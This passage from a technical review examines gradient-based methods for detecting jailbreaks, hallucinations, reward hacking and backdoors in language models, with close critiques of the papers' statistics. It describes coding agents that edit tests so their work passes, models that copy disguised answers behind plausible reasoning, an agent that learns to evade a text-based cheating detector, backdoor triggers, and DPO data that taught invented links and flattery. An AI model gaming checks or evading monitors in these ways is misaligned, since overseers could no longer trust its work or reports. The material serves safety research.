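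GradSafe did much worse against Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually steers the model towards harmful content. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the AUROC was 0.50 for single messages, no better than chance, and 0.31 for groups of three, which means the attacks usually scored as safer than ordinary conversations. Crescendo was not designed to evade gradient detectors. GradSafe also did poorly on a different model, Qwen2.5 7B, where no setting exceeded 0.59 even with a new reference and newly selected parameters. An operator would therefore have to repeat the whole validation for each model, using real traffic and successful attacks.

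### Grad Detect: a classifier on top of the similarities

GradSafe averages its similarities into one number. Grad Detect, the hallucination detector of Kamat and colleagues, instead trains a small network to combine them. At every layer of the model, Grad Detect compares a new question's gradient with its three reference gradients, one for each kind of answer: correct, incorrect or declined. This gives a table of similarities with a row for each layer and a column for each reference. The network, a four-layer transformer, processes the rows in order, so it can learn combinations such as a high similarity in one layer and a low one in another. Training it takes about 15 minutes on one GPU.

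The questions came from four public collections covering trivia, school science, obscure facts and common misconceptions. Another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with the known correct one, and a manual check of 500 labels found almost no disagreement. Kamat and colleagues balanced the classes, so guessing between correct and incorrect would give 50% accuracy. Grad Detect reached 71–78% across eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, with better results for larger models within each family.

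Grad Detect was at least 94% accurate at telling whether a model had answered or declined. Anyone can see this by reading the reply, but the method could still help before the model has written anything.

| Method | AUROC on trivia, range over eleven models | Time relative to a normal forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 | 2.0× |
| Semantic entropy: disagreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 0.74–0.81 | 10× |
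| Confidence: highest output probability | 0.73–0.79 | about 1× |
| Probe on last-layer activations | 0.69–0.77 | about 1× |
| Self-consistency: vote among five sampled answers | 0.61–0.68 | 5× |

Grad Detect has the highest AUROC for every model, but Kamat and colleagues describe its accuracy lead over semantic entropy as 10–12 percentage points, while their results table gives 3–6. They also describe the activation probe as better than every output-based method, although its accuracy in the table is below that of plain confidence for all eleven models, a poor result for a trained probe. The probe also used only the last layer, whereas Grad Detect combines information from many layers, so the comparison doesn't establish that gradients contain more information than activations.

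The comparison also lacks a classifier that reads only the question. Grad Detect never uses the model's answer, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. A text classifier might learn to do much the same by recognising hard questions.

### Reward hacking as a target

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards whatever an automatic checker can measure, such as whether the final answer matches the known one. *Reward hacking* means raising that reward by exploiting a gap between the check and the intended task. It's *explicit* if the model's written reasoning mentions the exploit and *implicit* if the reasoning looks like an honest solution.

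Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a test for implicit reward hacking. They put the correct answer to each maths problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID, and trained a model with rewards for correct answers. The model learned to copy the ID while writing out plausible working. To label its responses, they replaced the ID with a wrong answer. If the model was right with the correct ID but wrong with the false one, it had relied on the ID.

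The detector TRACE cuts a model's written reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer immediately. A model that has copied the answer can often give it after very little reasoning, while one that is solving the problem usually needs most of its reasoning first. TRACE needs no labelled examples of hacking.

Whoever labels examples of a fault must also decide whether failed attempts count. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that could edit the tests meant to check their programs. Detectors trained with only successful cheating labelled as bad had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising attempts in general, because failed attempts were labelled as good behaviour. Detectors trained with all attempts labelled as bad scored at least 0.94. The choice matters especially when a developer uses the detector in training, because failed attempts should be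 discouraged too.

### Gradient fingerprints, step by step

GRIFT, a method by Wang and colleagues, works on a batch of responses from one stage of training. It starts without labels and needs only a few later.

1. Add rank-32 adapters to the attention matrices in the five layers that change the activations most, and compute their gradient for the written response.
2. Project the gradient to 1,024 numbers and scale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
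3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters with *k-means*, which places two centres and assigns each fingerprint to the nearer one.
4. Take the 16 responses nearest each centre and have an expert label them as hacking, honest or unclear. Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.3 as the expert, without telling it what the loophole was. The cluster with the larger share of honest labels becomes the honest cluster.
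5. Score every response by its squared distances to the hacking centre (d₁) and the honest centre (d₂):

   score = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

A response with d₁ = 0.8 and d₂ = 1.0 scores 0.55. Any score above 0.5 means the response is closer to the hacking centre, but the score isn't a calibrated probability, so 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of such responses are hacks.

Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on the disguised-answer maths problems, on programming problems with a leaked solution, and on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The logic questions contain no planted hint, but a model can earn the reward by guessing. GPT-5 labelled a correct answer to these questions as a hack if the reasoning behind it was unsound, so this test is closer to detecting bad reasoning than to detecting the use of a particular loophole.

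| Task | GRIFT, F1 | TRACE, F1 | Text monitor, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80 | about 60 | about 40 |
| Programming | about 80 | about 60 | about 10 |
| Maths, early in training | 76–77 | at most 53 | at most 43 |

The text monitor was another language model that read each response and judged whether it was a hack. TRACE scored low early in maths training, but in its original tests it scored close to 100 on a model that had already learned to copy the hint. GRIFT's main advantage on maths is therefore that it works earlier, when a developer can still intervene.

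The method also stops working later in training. Its F1 on maths fell to 67 at step 15 and to 16 at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so when almost every response is a hack, it may split the hacks between both clusters. On the logic questions, a third cluster had appeared by step 25, and two clusters no longer fitted the data well. A developer would need to start checking early and watch for changes in the clusters.

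### Filtering hacks out of the training data

Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to repair partly corrupted models. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses from the model and kept those with correct final answers. They then filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. *True accuracy* in the table counts only answers that pass the test with false hints. The logic questions have no hints, so for them it is ordinary test accuracy.

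| Training | Maths, true accuracy | Programming, true accuracy | Logic, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data from the start | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Loophole present, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Model before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned after TRACE filtering | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned after GRIFT filtering | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

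GRIFT outperformed the other repair methods on all three tasks. On maths, 88% of the responses it selected passed the test with false hints, compared with 71% for TRACE. The resulting model still closed only about a third of the gap between the starting point and clean training.

GRIFT's leads over TRACE of 2.1 points in maths and 3.1 points in logic correspond to about nine of 440 problems and seven of 230. Chance could produce differences of that size. The lead in programming is more convincing, at about 21 of 271 problems.

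The programming clusters were also more mixed than the expert's labels suggested. GPT-5.3 labelled 94–100% of the responses near the centre of the honest cluster as honest, but the test with false hints gave an honest share of only 55–59% for the whole cluster. Responses near a centre may be less mixed than the rest of the cluster, but a developer who relied on those 16 labels would have greatly underestimated how many hacks remained.

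This experiment filtered the data only once. Using a detector as a penalty throughout reinforcement learning is harder, because the model can learn to avoid detection. When Jiang and colleagues penalised cheating with a classifier based on word frequencies, its AUROC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The agent had mostly stopped writing comments in the code it used to cheat. A strong penalty based on activations kept cheating to 1–5% of passing solutions, compared with 82–91% without a penalty. It is unknown whether gradient fingerprints would still detect cheating if they were used as a penalty during training.

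### Weak points in the GRIFT comparisons

An F1 score depends on which class counts as positive, and Wang and colleagues don't say which they used. If P of N responses are positive, a detector that labels everything positive has an F1 of 2P/(N + P). Their comparison of response lengths at step 5 lists 226 hacks and 32 honest responses for logic, and 109 hacks and 261 honest responses for maths. If the detection tests had the same mix, the results would compare as follows.

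| Task | GRIFT | Label everything a hack (hacks positive) | Label everything honest (honest responses positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 83 | 93 | 22 |
| Maths | 77 | 46 | 83 |

If the reported scores are F1 for one class, a detector that always gives the same answer would beat GRIFT on one of the two tasks, whichever class is counted as positive. If the scores instead average the F1 of both classes, a constant answer would score below 50 and would not beat GRIFT. Reporting AUROC, or F1 for each class separately, would show whether GRIFT does better than a constant answer on both tasks.

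The text monitors were also weaker than they could have been, because they were Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, well behind the frontier when the study appeared. Wang and colleagues cite the cost of running GPT-5 on every response and describe their monitor as representative, not as the best available. But when GPT-5.3 labelled the clusters from the text alone, it marked at most 16% of the programming responses near the hacking centre as honest. It may have marked some of the others as unclear, but the low percentage suggests that a frontier monitor would do much better than an F1 of 10.

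The comparison with activations is mixed. Wang and colleagues clustered activations from the same five layers and got F1 scores of 65, 66 and 61 on maths at steps 5, 10 and 15, compared with 77, 76 and 67 for gradients. The test is reasonably fair because the clustering and labelling were the same for both. They also used labelled examples to train a linear classifier on the activations, which scored 49 at all three steps. They concluded that linear classifiers can't detect reward hacking.

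That conclusion doesn't follow from their results. The boundary between two k-means clusters is flat, so assigning each response to the nearer centre is itself a linear classification, and it scored up to 66 on activations from the same layers. A classifier trained with labels should be able to find a boundary at least as good, so its failure points to a problem with the training or the choice of inputs rather than missing information in the activations.

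Other researchers have detected reward hacking from activations with simple classifiers. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to distinguish a model fine-tuned on reward hacks from a normal one. The F1 against GPT-4o's judgements was 0.76 to 0.96 on models whose fine-tuning data contained 5% to 100% hacks. Jiang and colleagues' monitor reached an AUROC of 0.987 using only activations and added about 3 milliseconds.

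Those tasks were easier in some ways. Jiang and colleagues trained on 133,000 labelled attempts, and they prompted the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". The cheating was also often visible in the finished code, where a classifier using simple features of the files scored 0.985. GRIFT needs only 32 labels and is meant to detect hacks hidden behind plausible reasoning. A well-trained activation classifier still needs to be tested on GRIFT's data with the same number of labels.

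GRIFT's running time is uncertain too. The runtime table lists 2.82 minutes with five layers, 10.2 minutes with adapters in every layer and 120 minutes for full gradients. Its caption labels these as times per response, but gives about 10 minutes for the "full-layer" setting, which matches the adapter figure rather than the full-gradient one. At 2.82 minutes each, the 2,297 programming examples would take four and a half days for a single checkpoint. Grad Detect needs less than a tenth of a second per question on a model of similar size, though with much shorter targets, so GRIFT's figures may be totals for a batch. The ratio between the settings may still be right, but an engineer would have to time the method before planning to use it during training.

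## Putting an update into words

A similarity score can show that a new input resembles a known fault, but not what a model would learn from training on that input. To find that out, researchers have to translate the update the input would cause into terms a person can read. They have used words from the model's vocabulary, sparse autoencoder features, and directions that an algorithm finds in the gradients. A readable translation can still be wrong, so each one needs a test that it would fail if it were wrong.

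### Gradients as tokens

The *logit lens* takes an activation from the middle of a language model and passes it straight to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. This ranks every token in the vocabulary, often with words related to the coming prediction near the top. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to gradients in *Backward Lens*, as far as they knew for the first time.

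"Backward Lens" focuses on the feed-forward block, which has two weight matrices. The first reads from the residual stream and sets how strongly each hidden unit responds. The second turns those responses into a vector that is added to the residual stream. The gradient for each matrix is a sum of outer products of errors and activations, one for each token, so a ten-token prompt produces a gradient of rank ten at most. Ten vectors are therefore enough to describe it, while reading it unit by unit would mean decoding thousands. The lens works only on vectors as wide as the residual stream, which are the incoming activations for the first matrix and the errors passed back for the second.

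Suppose a researcher wants a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", and the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.7, "Argentina" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.1. The errors are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. The output layer passes back the sum of the three words' output weights, each multiplied by that word's error. Gradient descent subtracts this vector, so the update adds 0.9 times the weights for "Paris" and subtracts 0.7 times those for "Barcelona" and 0.2 times those for "Argentina". The lens ranks "Paris" last for the vector before it is subtracted, so Katz and colleagues read the rankings of error vectors from the bottom up.

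The paper calls the combined effect of the two updates "imprint and shift". The update to the first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the incoming activation, which changes how strongly the hidden units respond to similar activations later. The update to the second matrix shifts those units' output towards the target. In the paper's Messi example, the imprinted activation decodes to "team" and the shift to "Paris". For an edit that made GPT-2 small answer "Paris" to "Obama grew up in", the errors decoded to "Paris" in most layers and sometimes to related words such as "Macron". Some readings in the lowest layers made little sense.

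Finding "Paris" is weak evidence that the method works, because the researcher chose that target and the gradient contains it by construction. "Team" comes from an activation, so a logit lens would have found it without a backward pass. The size of the errors is more informative, because it shows where the update would be largest. In GPT-2 XL, the errors in the first layers were largest at the words naming the subject, and the errors in the second quarter of the layers were largest at the last word of the prompt. At most other words, they were close to zero.

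A stricter test is to write an update by hand. If the reading captures what the gradient does, adding the target's embedding, multiplied by the last token's activation, to a feed-forward layer's second matrix should have much the same effect as a gradient update. Katz and colleagues tried this on 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, without a backward pass. The model gave the new answer 99.4% of the time, and 41.6% of the time when they rephrased the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning of one feed-forward layer came close to the same results, with 100% on the original prompts and 46.1% on rephrased ones. ROME, a specialised editing method, reached 71.9% on rephrased prompts. Katz and colleagues warn that their edits may shift the output rather than change the stored fact.

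*MicroLens* (2026) supports that warning. Adding a word's logit-lens direction to the last token's activation made the model say the word at least 90% of the time from about the seventh layer onwards. But in two tests of replacing a fact that the model was reasoning with, the logit-lens direction succeeded in only 2% and 16% of cases. For facts, *MicroLens* recommends the *Jacobian lens*, which first multiplies the activation by a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform it. An update that decodes cleanly to a word may therefore teach a model to say the word without changing the facts it uses.

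Katz and colleagues studied single edits with plain gradient descent. Adam's rescaling breaks up the outer products and can raise the gradient's rank, so a few vectors may no longer describe the update. Katz and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which Katz and Wolf (2024) studied in *Reversed Attention*. They showed that the backward pass through an attention layer implicitly computes a second attention matrix, and they used these matrices to alter the model's attention without changing its weights.

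### Gradients as features

No single token stands for a habit such as talking like a pirate. Sparse autoencoder features often do have labels of this kind, and Goodfire used them for the chart of arithmetic in pirate speech described in the first section. In words, the score of a feature is the inner product of its direction with the gradient in the residual stream, weighted by the feature's activation and averaged over the text's tokens. In symbols,

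score of feature f = average over tokens t of aₜ(f) × (d(f) · ∇ₜL)

where aₜ(f) is the feature's activation at token t, d(f) is its direction, and ∇ₜL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at that token.

A feature contributes its activation times its direction to the residual stream. If that contribution grew by 1% at one token, the loss would change by about 1% of the product in the formula. The score therefore estimates how the loss would change if the feature's contribution grew slightly throughout the text. Gradients point in the direction that increases the loss, so a feature that training would strengthen gets a negative score. The table below reverses the sign, labels the inner product "pull", and uses invented numbers for a text of two tokens.

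| Feature | Activation × pull, token 1 | Activation × pull, token 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 × 0.3 | 1 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pirate speech | 1 × 0.5 | 1 × 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sentences opening with "So" | 1 × 0.4 | 1 × (−0.4) | 0 |
| Sea songs | 0 × 0.9 | 0 × 0.7 | 0 |

The update would strengthen arithmetic and pirate speech equally. A developer who watched only the loss would see the model improving and might assume it was improving only at arithmetic. The third feature helps at one token and hurts at the other, so it doesn't show up in the average, but it would in a token-by-token display.

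The last row shows a more serious problem. The gradient points most strongly towards sea songs, but that feature scores zero because the model isn't using it. As with input C in the first section, the score misses features that the text would switch on for the first time. The autoencoder can add to this bias. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues point out in *Features that Make a Difference* that autoencoders trained only on activations tend to neglect features with small activations, even when those features strongly influence the output.

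Goodfire calls the method "somewhat hacky" and presents the chart as an illustration. The essay states that training on many such texts improves a model's maths and makes it always talk like a pirate, but it doesn't compare the size of each component with the size of the change that followed. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune one model on the pirate problems and another on the same problems in plain English, then measure maths accuracy, pirate speech on unrelated questions, and how often sentences open with "So". If the chart is right, the features with the largest scores should change most. Repeating the decomposition on a network with random weights would be a useful control, because labels that look just as sensible there can't describe anything the network has learned.

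Drechsel and Herbold avoid the labelling problem by choosing the concept first, which limits their method to concepts someone has thought to look for. They take the difference between the gradients for "she" and "he" in the same sentence and average it over many sentences to get a direction for gender. They then add this direction to the weights to see whether the model's predictions change. Across 15 tasks and ten models, directions built from gradients changed behaviour more effectively than directions built from activations. Most of that advantage came from activation gradients, which supports Goodfire's decision to work with them.

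### Removing one lesson from an update

With the pirate chart in hand, a developer might want to keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate speech. The obvious way is to subtract the gradient's component along the unwanted direction. For a direction d of length 1, the gradient g becomes

g − (g · d)d

Goodfire reports that this eventually fails, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it.

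Suppose two weights both contribute to pirate speech, whose strength is s = w₁ + w₂, and the loss is (1 − s)²/2, which is lowest at s = 1. Both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. If both weights can change, s reaches 0.99 after 20 steps. If the developer blocks every change to w₁, s initially rises half as fast, but it still reaches 0.88 after 20 steps and continues towards 1, entirely through w₂.

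A real network has far more alternative routes. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two members of Goodfire, attributes the failure to the very large number of dimensions in which gradient descent can work. The direction may also go out of date, since the meaning of a model's components can drift during training. The label "pirate speech" may therefore be correct for the direction but cover only one of the ways the text could teach that habit.

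Goodfire says other algorithms can select among the lessons in an update, but the essay doesn't explain how they work. A commenter in *goodfire and training on interpretability* objects that any such selection would push learning into parts of the model that nobody understands. A later section discusses this dispute.

### Recording every gradient in a small run

A researcher can also collect many gradients and look for directions that recur, instead of supplying a vocabulary. *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, an informal online report, describes an early attempt with a small classifier of handwritten digits. It saved the gradient at each of about 2,000 training steps and applied a *singular value decomposition*, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The full calculation crashed the computer, so the report used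 random samples of 300 or 400 steps and checked that the resulting directions also fitted other steps well. On average, 92.5 directions had a singular value of at least a tenth of the largest.

The author compared 92.5 with the 2,000 directions that unrelated gradients might produce, which gives 5%. But 400 gradients can have at most 400 directions, and 92.5 is 23% of that. The cut-off at a tenth can also make the count too low, as one commenter's example shows. If each of 1,000 updates points in a completely new direction and the nth has length 1/n, only the first ten pass the cut-off. A low count may therefore mean only that updates shrink during training, not that they have anything in common. The author agreed that random matrices would make a better baseline.

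Even a small number of directions may be hard to interpret. Another commenter decomposed 400 snapshots of a small model's weights, after the model had learned a mathematical task, and found only five large directions. One seemed to correspond to memorised examples, and subtracting it from the model improved generalisation, which is good evidence for that interpretation. The others were hard to interpret, even though researchers already knew which trigonometric identities the model used.

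Part of the difficulty is that the decomposition forces the directions to be at right angles to each other and lets every gradient be a mixture of all of them. The updates for learning arithmetic and learning to write lists, for example, need not be at right angles. Saving every gradient is also impractical for a large model, as the storage figures in the section on computing updates showed.

### Gradient Atoms

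*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) replaced this with a decomposition in which each gradient uses only a few directions. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open language model, with rank-8 adapters on 5,000 instruction-response pairs covering tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction, coding and creative writing. Rosser then analysed the gradients in five steps.

1. Compute the gradient of each document for the adapters' 2.2 million parameters.
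2. In each of 136 adapter matrices, keep the gradient's components along 50 directions chosen by EK-FAC, and divide each component by the square root of its curvature. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
3. Scale each result to length 1, then use *sparse dictionary learning* to find 500 directions, or *atoms*, such that each document's gradient is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them.
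4. Take the 20 documents that use an atom most and average the cosine similarity between their original gradients over all pairs. This is the atom's *coherence*.
5. Convert the atom back into a change to the adapters' weights, and add or subtract it to see how the model's behaviour changes.

The square root in the second step connects the method to influence functions. If two gradients have components gⱼ and gⱼ′ along a direction with curvature hⱼ, dividing both by √hⱼ makes their product gⱼgⱼ′/hⱼ. The dot product of two scaled gradients is therefore their influence score, except for the directions Rosser discarded. Documents share an atom when they would influence each other strongly for their size, without anyone having to specify a query behaviour. The analysis took about 25 minutes, not counting the curvature estimates.

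The results depended heavily on the strength of the sparsity penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, a typical atom drew on about 2,500 documents and mixed unrelated tasks. With 0.1, it drew on about 100. With 1.0, every weight was zero, so the method found nothing.

Of the 500 atoms, 5 had a coherence above 0.5 and 43 above 0.1. Rosser labelled the top 50 by reading their documents. The five most coherent were short factual answers (0.73), grammar editing, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories (0.61). The atoms grouped documents by the kind of response they required rather than by subject, so questions about history and science could share one. Bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms. Two others captured asking for missing input, which Rosser calls refusal, though it is unrelated to refusing harmful requests.

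Most of the other atoms are noise or broad mixtures, according to Rosser. However, the algorithm finds atoms in gradients corrected for curvature, while coherence is calculated from uncorrected gradients, in which high-curvature directions dominate, so a genuine pattern in low-curvature directions could score poorly. It's also hard to interpret a coherence of 0.1 without knowing the average for 20 random documents from the same dataset, which the paper doesn't give.

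### Steering as a test of atoms

Adding an atom to the weights tests its label better than reading its documents does, because a wrong label should predict the wrong change in behaviour. Rosser tested five atoms with 100 questions each. About 60 of the questions invited the behaviour and the rest did not. The table gives the highest and lowest rates over five strengths in both directions.

| Atom | Coherence | Rate before steering | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
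|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Requests for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is far too large to be chance. The smaller increases are less certain, because a rate based on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points and picking the highest of ten settings favours lucky results. The increases of 1 and 5 points are therefore weak evidence of a real effect, and the 12-point increase may be an overestimate.

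The decreases are weaker evidence than they look, because a large enough change in almost any direction will damage a model, and a damaged model may stop writing lists or answering yes and no. Rosser notes that the model became incoherent at high strengths of the yes-or-no atom. With the atom for missing input, it stopped asking for clarification and replied "Okay." instead. Changes of the same size in random directions would show how much of the suppression comes from general damage, but the paper does not report this control. It also describes all five behaviours as suppressed to near zero, although code fell only to 28%.

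All of these rates come from simple pattern matching. A response counted as a bulleted list if at least two lines began with a dash, an asterisk or a bullet, and as code if it contained a marked code block. These rules work well for formatting, but they don't check whether the code runs or whether the list answers the question. They would be of little use for measuring the effect of an atom that made a model more flattering or more willing to deceive.

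Coherence didn't predict how well an atom would steer the model. Bulleted and numbered lists had the same coherence, but the rate of bulleted lists rose by 61 points and that of numbered lists by 1. The most coherent atom rose by only 12 points. Numbered lists may have had little room to rise, since only about 60 of the questions invited them and the rate was already 58%. Five atoms are too few to show that coherence and steerability are unrelated, but a developer can't safely ignore atoms with low coherence.

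Steering also doesn't show whether the documents behind an atom taught the model the behaviour. Gemma could write bulleted lists before this fine-tuning, so the atom may just control an existing skill. To test this, a researcher would have to remove the 143 documents that use the bulleted-list atom, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after removing 143 other documents at random. Rare behaviours are a further concern for auditors, because a handful of poisoned documents may be too few to get their own atom.

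### Tests with a known answer

A more direct way to check a reading is to train a model to have a known hidden behaviour, then test whether a method can recover that behaviour from the change in the weights. Existing tests of this kind use the total change from a fine-tuning run, which is much larger than the update that one input would produce.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it was changed. They prepared 4,760 small weight changes, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic when a secret code appeared in the prompt. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these changes and tested whether it could name the topics of the other 100. On Qwen3-4B, another language model rated the answers 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth, compared with 1.21 when the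 fine-tuned model was asked directly, without the adapter.

The topic adapter did not learn to describe weight changes in general. When the changes came from training on news stories and the task was to give the headline, it scored 1.25, while an adapter trained for headlines scored 4.22. Separate adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic recovered none of the 100 codes on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than describing a behaviour, because it could require working backwards through whatever the model uses to recognise the code.

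In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) decoded weight changes into tokens instead. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of a backdoored copy, found the main directions of change in the matrices that write to the residual stream, and passed these directions through a refined Jacobian lens. A word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Someone who didn't know that word would have to pick it out from 16 ranked lists per layer. An attacker could also defeat the method by reordering a layer's hidden units, which changes the weights but not what the model computes.

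The same study looked for triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream. Each update to these matrices adds copies of incoming activations, which Katz and colleagues called the "imprint", so the trigger should leave a trace there. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in a harmless control model, which Petrowitsch and colleagues had trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The method correctly identified a word the model had learned to detect, but it could not show that the word would set off any behaviour.

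## Predicting what a dataset will teach before training on it

Before training on a large dataset, while the data is still easy to change, a developer wants to know which behaviours the whole dataset will make more common in their model, including unintended ones. This requires more than an account of single updates.

Reading a dataset may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on examples of a narrow flaw, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a preference from data that never mentions it. For example, a model can come to favour pandas after training on number sequences written by another model that was told to love pandas.

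Several recent methods forecast such changes without computing a parameter gradient. They rely on activations, or on another language model's reading of the data.

### Preference data and DPO

Each entry in a *preference dataset* has a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model π on these pairs by comparing it with π₀, a frozen copy from before training:

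Δ = log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Here σ is the function that turned scores into probabilities in the two-weight classifier, and β is a fixed scale. Differentiating the loss gives

gradient = −β(1 − σ(βΔ)) × [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so Δ is zero and the factor in front is −β/2 for every pair. The would-be update is then proportional to the difference between the gradients for the two responses, and much of what the responses share cancels out. If the chosen responses tend to contain more links than the rejected ones, the update pushes the model towards using links, whether or not the labellers cared about them.

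Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe where this process ends. If training maximises a reward r while penalising distance from π₀, the best possible model satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

When the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, each concept multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. Suppose a model includes a link in 40% of its answers and the preference data favour links by a factor of 2.7. The odds of a link rise from 0.4 : 0.6 to 1.08 : 0.6, so 64% of answers will contain one. This calculation assumes that the concepts are independent, which is often false.

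### From concepts to a forecast

*Anatomy of Post-Training* is the full paper on predictive data debugging, the method Goodfire used to examine about 260,000 preference pairs. The pairs come from Dolci, an open dataset behind the OLMo models. The main version of the method looks for concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected responses:

1. Run each prompt and both its responses through the model before DPO, and record how often each sparse autoencoder feature is active in each response.
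2. Group features that tend to be active on the same texts. This gave 814 clusters, each standing for a concept such as religious discussion.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response. Ignoring which response was chosen keeps the grouping from assuming the result.
4. For each pair and concept, count the features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in the chosen response only. Subtract the number that are active in the rejected response only, and divide by the number of features in the concept.
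5. Average these scores within each group of pairs and subtract the average for all other pairs. Keep the result if it has the same sign in both halves of the data.

Suppose a concept has ten features. In one pair, six are active only in the chosen response, one only in the rejected response and three in both, so the score is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. If the average score is 0.5 within a group and 0.1 elsewhere, the effect for that group is 0.4. Subtracting the average elsewhere prevents a general difference, such as longer chosen responses, from making unrelated concepts appear to be favoured in that group.

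A second version starts with a type of prompt and identifies which concepts the preferred responses add or remove. This matters for refusals because an overall count might show that the data reward refusing, but a developer needs to know whether they reward refusing dangerous requests or ordinary requests for advice.

### What an R² of 0.9 measures

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each concept had changed. The main version of the forecast accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), and the version that begins with prompts accounted for 58%. The lower figure is unsurprising, since a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

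Even with an R² of 0.9, the method may predict fewer than 90% of new behaviours. The same autoencoder produces both the prediction and the measurement, so both would miss any behaviour for which it has no feature. The prompts also came from the training data, so the result may not hold for other kinds of request. A few widespread changes, for example in formatting, could produce a high R² even if the method predicted rare behaviours badly.

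Goodfire argues that a language model reading the dataset has to guess what training will do, whereas activations allow a direct measurement. But activations before training are also only evidence about the outcome. To support the claim, Goodfire would have to give a strong language model the same pairs and compare its forecast and the activation-based forecast with the same trained model.

### Surprises in the preference pairs

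The method's most useful results are specific groups of examples that a developer can read.

| Behaviour that DPO strengthened | What the chosen responses did | Result of the best intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Accepted a fictional excuse for the request | More refusals of harmful requests |
| Inventing links | Added links for sensitive topics | Partial but statistically reliable reduction |
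| Flattery about physics | Praised speculative or meaningless ideas | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Writing crude fan fiction | Described fish dying from a character's flatulence | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Naming benchmarks | Included details of well-known test sets | No statistically reliable reduction |

The effect on refusals appeared in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the largest of which used a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. After DPO, the models refused fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones, so a developer who tested only harmless requests might welcome the change.

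Nearly all the links were invented, though they looked helpful until someone checked them. The flattery was even easier to miss, because standard tests showed little overall change in *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But after DPO, the model praised users for pseudo-profound physics questions that it had previously answered neutrally. A developer is unlikely to test for this praise, or for the fish stories, without first seeing the examples.

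### Trying to change the lesson

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to keep the benefits of DPO without the side effects. The simplest is to filter out the examples or tokens that show an unwanted behaviour. *Reward shaping* replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s is a concept's score and λ sets the strength of the correction. *Activation steering* adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. *Inoculation prompting* similarly adds an explicit request for the behaviour to the training prompt, then removes it after training.

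Reward shaping worked most consistently for refusals. It can also strengthen a behaviour beyond what the data support, whereas filtering can only remove examples. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the refusal results exclude it.

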